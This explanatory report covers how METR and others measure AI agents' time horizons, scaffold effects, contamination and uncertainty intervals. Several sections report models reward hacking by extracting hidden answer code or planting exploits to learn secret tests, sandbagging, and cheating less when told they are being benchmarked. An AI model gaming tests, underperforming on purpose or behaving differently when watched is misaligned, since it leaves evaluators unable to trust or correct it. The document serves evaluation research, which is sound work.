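METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search for these runs that began with unusually high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with continuous scores. Where the researchers found reward hacking, they read every run of that kind of task and found many more attempts, most of which had not produced high scores because the exploits failed. The method did not work on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, because many of those tasks are scored only as pass or fail, and a pass obtained by cheating gets the same score as any other pass.

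The problem was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in its standard scaffold. It defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

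The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given here |

All three ways of scoring cheating attempts have drawbacks. Counting them as failures can underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving the attempts out removed data from some of the most informative tasks. R&D World quotes METR's conclusion that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

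More runs of the same tasks would narrow the intervals but not settle which treatment of the cheating runs is right. It would be better to close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. If the model then passed without cheating, the earlier cheating had hidden a real ability. METR suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators could vary those too.

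### How runs and tasks enter METR's interval

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's results. If a task takes a human expert time t, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. As of March 2026, the set contained about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR typically ran each task eight times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a standard evaluation with six runs per task, followed by checks for reward hacking.

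METR calculates the 95% interval by resampling its data at three levels. It draws task families at random, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, allowing repeats each time. It then refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The interval reflects both luck in the runs and the choice of tasks, but it is calculated as if the scores and the human completion times were correct.

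The choice of tasks affects scores far more than luck in the runs does. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If the tasks with mixed results all had a 50% success rate, the between-task variance would be 0.167 and the within-task variance 0.083. Running each task six times would reduce the within-task contribution to 0.014, or about 8% of the remaining variance.

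According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's original set had only 14 tasks that took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. With 14 tasks like those in the GPT-5 example, running each task six times would give the average success rate a standard error of 11.4 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 10.9.

Changing the set of tasks can therefore shift the result noticeably. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task set and new software for running it in January 2026, the estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. The new estimates for the 14 re-tested models generally lay within the old intervals, which suggests that the intervals accounted for this source of uncertainty reasonably well.

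An interval is less trustworthy when the model passes nearly every task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* initially estimated that the model could complete tasks of up to 150 minutes without writing out its reasoning. Adding longer artificial tasks reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour, which excludes the original figure. METR likewise warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

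### What METR's interval leaves out

METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 tested how far other reasonable choices would change the 12-hour estimate.

| Choice or error | Effect on the 50% time horizon | Does the interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | Often up to a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Using only the private tasks | Falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min | Only as variation in the choice of tasks |
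| Fitting a different curve | Up to 35% lower | No |
| Errors in human completion times | Perhaps 30% lower, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | No |

The human completion times are rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For tasks without a successful human attempt, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of those estimates come within a factor of four. The longest times in the data are more likely to be overestimates, and they most affect the results for the strongest models.

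Better results can also lower the estimate from the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the curve slope gently and predict more success on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply. The 80% time horizon rose, as one would expect, almost doubling to over two hours.

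These alternative estimates mostly fall within METR's wide interval, which is somewhat reassuring about the analysis. The interval could still be too narrow if several of the errors occurred together.

Calculations from software tasks cannot establish how well models do other kinds of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve quickly at tasks that software can check,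 but remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Whether the model or the scaffold failed

When an agent fails a task every time, the cause may be the model, the scaffold or how the two work together. Running the same agent more times can't show which. To find out, an evaluator has to try the model in other scaffolds, and other models in the same scaffold.

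*When Agents Fail* is the largest recent experiment of this kind. Zhang and colleagues combined four models with four scaffolds and tested them on up to six benchmarks, with four runs per task. They analysed 52,168 trajectories, including those from some extra set-ups. The table gives the average success rates on 45 programming tasks from SWE-bench.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
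|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

The best scaffold depends on the model. Moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode more than doubled MiniMax's success rate but slightly lowered DeepSeek's. There is therefore no single number for how much of a failure is due to the scaffold.

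Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the models can reverse when the scaffold changes. DeepSeek scored 5.6 points higher than MiniMax in Codex CLI but 30.6 points lower in OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, DeepSeek's lead in Codex CLI could easily be luck. The 36-point change in the gap between the models is too large to dismiss as luck, so the evidence that the scaffold affects the models differently is stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek is better in Codex CLI.

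The best scaffold also depends on the task. MiniMax did poorly in Codex CLI on SWE-bench, but on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with a lot of information, it averaged 87.0% in Codex CLI and no more than 24.0% in any of the other three scaffolds. GPT-5.5 averaged 76.0% on LOCA-Bench in Codex CLI. An evaluator who used only the other three scaffolds could have wrongly concluded that MiniMax could not do this kind of work.

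Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a run ended normally and left something the grader could score, to help locate the cause of a failure. They call this the valid completion rate. A low rate suggests problems with time limits, command formatting or submission. A high rate with a low score suggests that the problem was in what the agent did during the task.

Even when runs end normally, there may be a problem with the scaffold. All of Kimi's ClawMark runs in Codex CLI ended normally, but they averaged only 12. In DeepAgents, just over half of Kimi's runs ended normally, and the average was 58.7.

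To test one possible explanation for the low scores, the researchers searched the trajectories for runs in which Kimi stated an intention to act and then sent neither a command nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of its runs in Pi CLI (where it also scored about 12), 6.75% in Codex CLI, and none in the two higher-scoring scaffolds. But within Pi CLI and Codex CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones, so something else must account for most of the gap of more than 45 points between the two pairs of scaffolds.

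Each scaffold in the experiment was a complete program with its own prompts, tools and rules for recovering from errors. Comparing them shows how much the choice of scaffold matters, but not which part is responsible. To find that out, an evaluator would have to change one part at a time. Buchanan and colleagues did this with time limits and found that extra time removed most of one gap between scaffolds.

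### Leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

A model may also pass a task every time because it has memorized the solution, so low variance is not evidence against a leak into the training data. A useful test is to compare scores on public tasks with scores on private tasks of similar difficulty.

METR made this comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 and found a 40% fall on private tasks, which looked suspicious. Most of the fall came from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. Opus 4.5 had never passed one of these tasks, which involves training a small language model, but Opus 4.6 passed it on every run. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks of this kind. METR suspected that the fall mainly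 showed how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate. Newly written optimisation tasks would be a better test, since a model that is really good at such work should do well on them too.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. If it consistently hid an ability, it would fail every run, and the 3/n bound would describe its behaviour in the test instead of its ability. Evaluators therefore look for other evidence. METR (2025) examined GPT-5's reasoning and used a checklist of information from the model's developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about its development, and a version METR calls "railfree". Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a plan to fail, but not finding one doesn't prove that none existed.

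Evaluators can also change the model's reasons for holding back, for example by varying whether a task looks like a test or by training a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. If a little training raised scores a lot on new tasks of the same kind, the model probably had much of the ability already. This would not by itself show that the earlier failures were deliberate, since poor instructions could also have hidden the ability.

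A single cue can change how often a model cheats. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, covered one environment and measured cheating rather than sandbagging, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

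The result still bears on reports that models are becoming more honest. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a claim that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If a model cheats less when it knows it is being tested, a low rate in the test could understate how often it cheats elsewhere. Repeating the same prompt hundreds of times would only measure the rate for that prompt more precisely, whereas adding or removing one sentence can reveal whether the prompt affects the rate.
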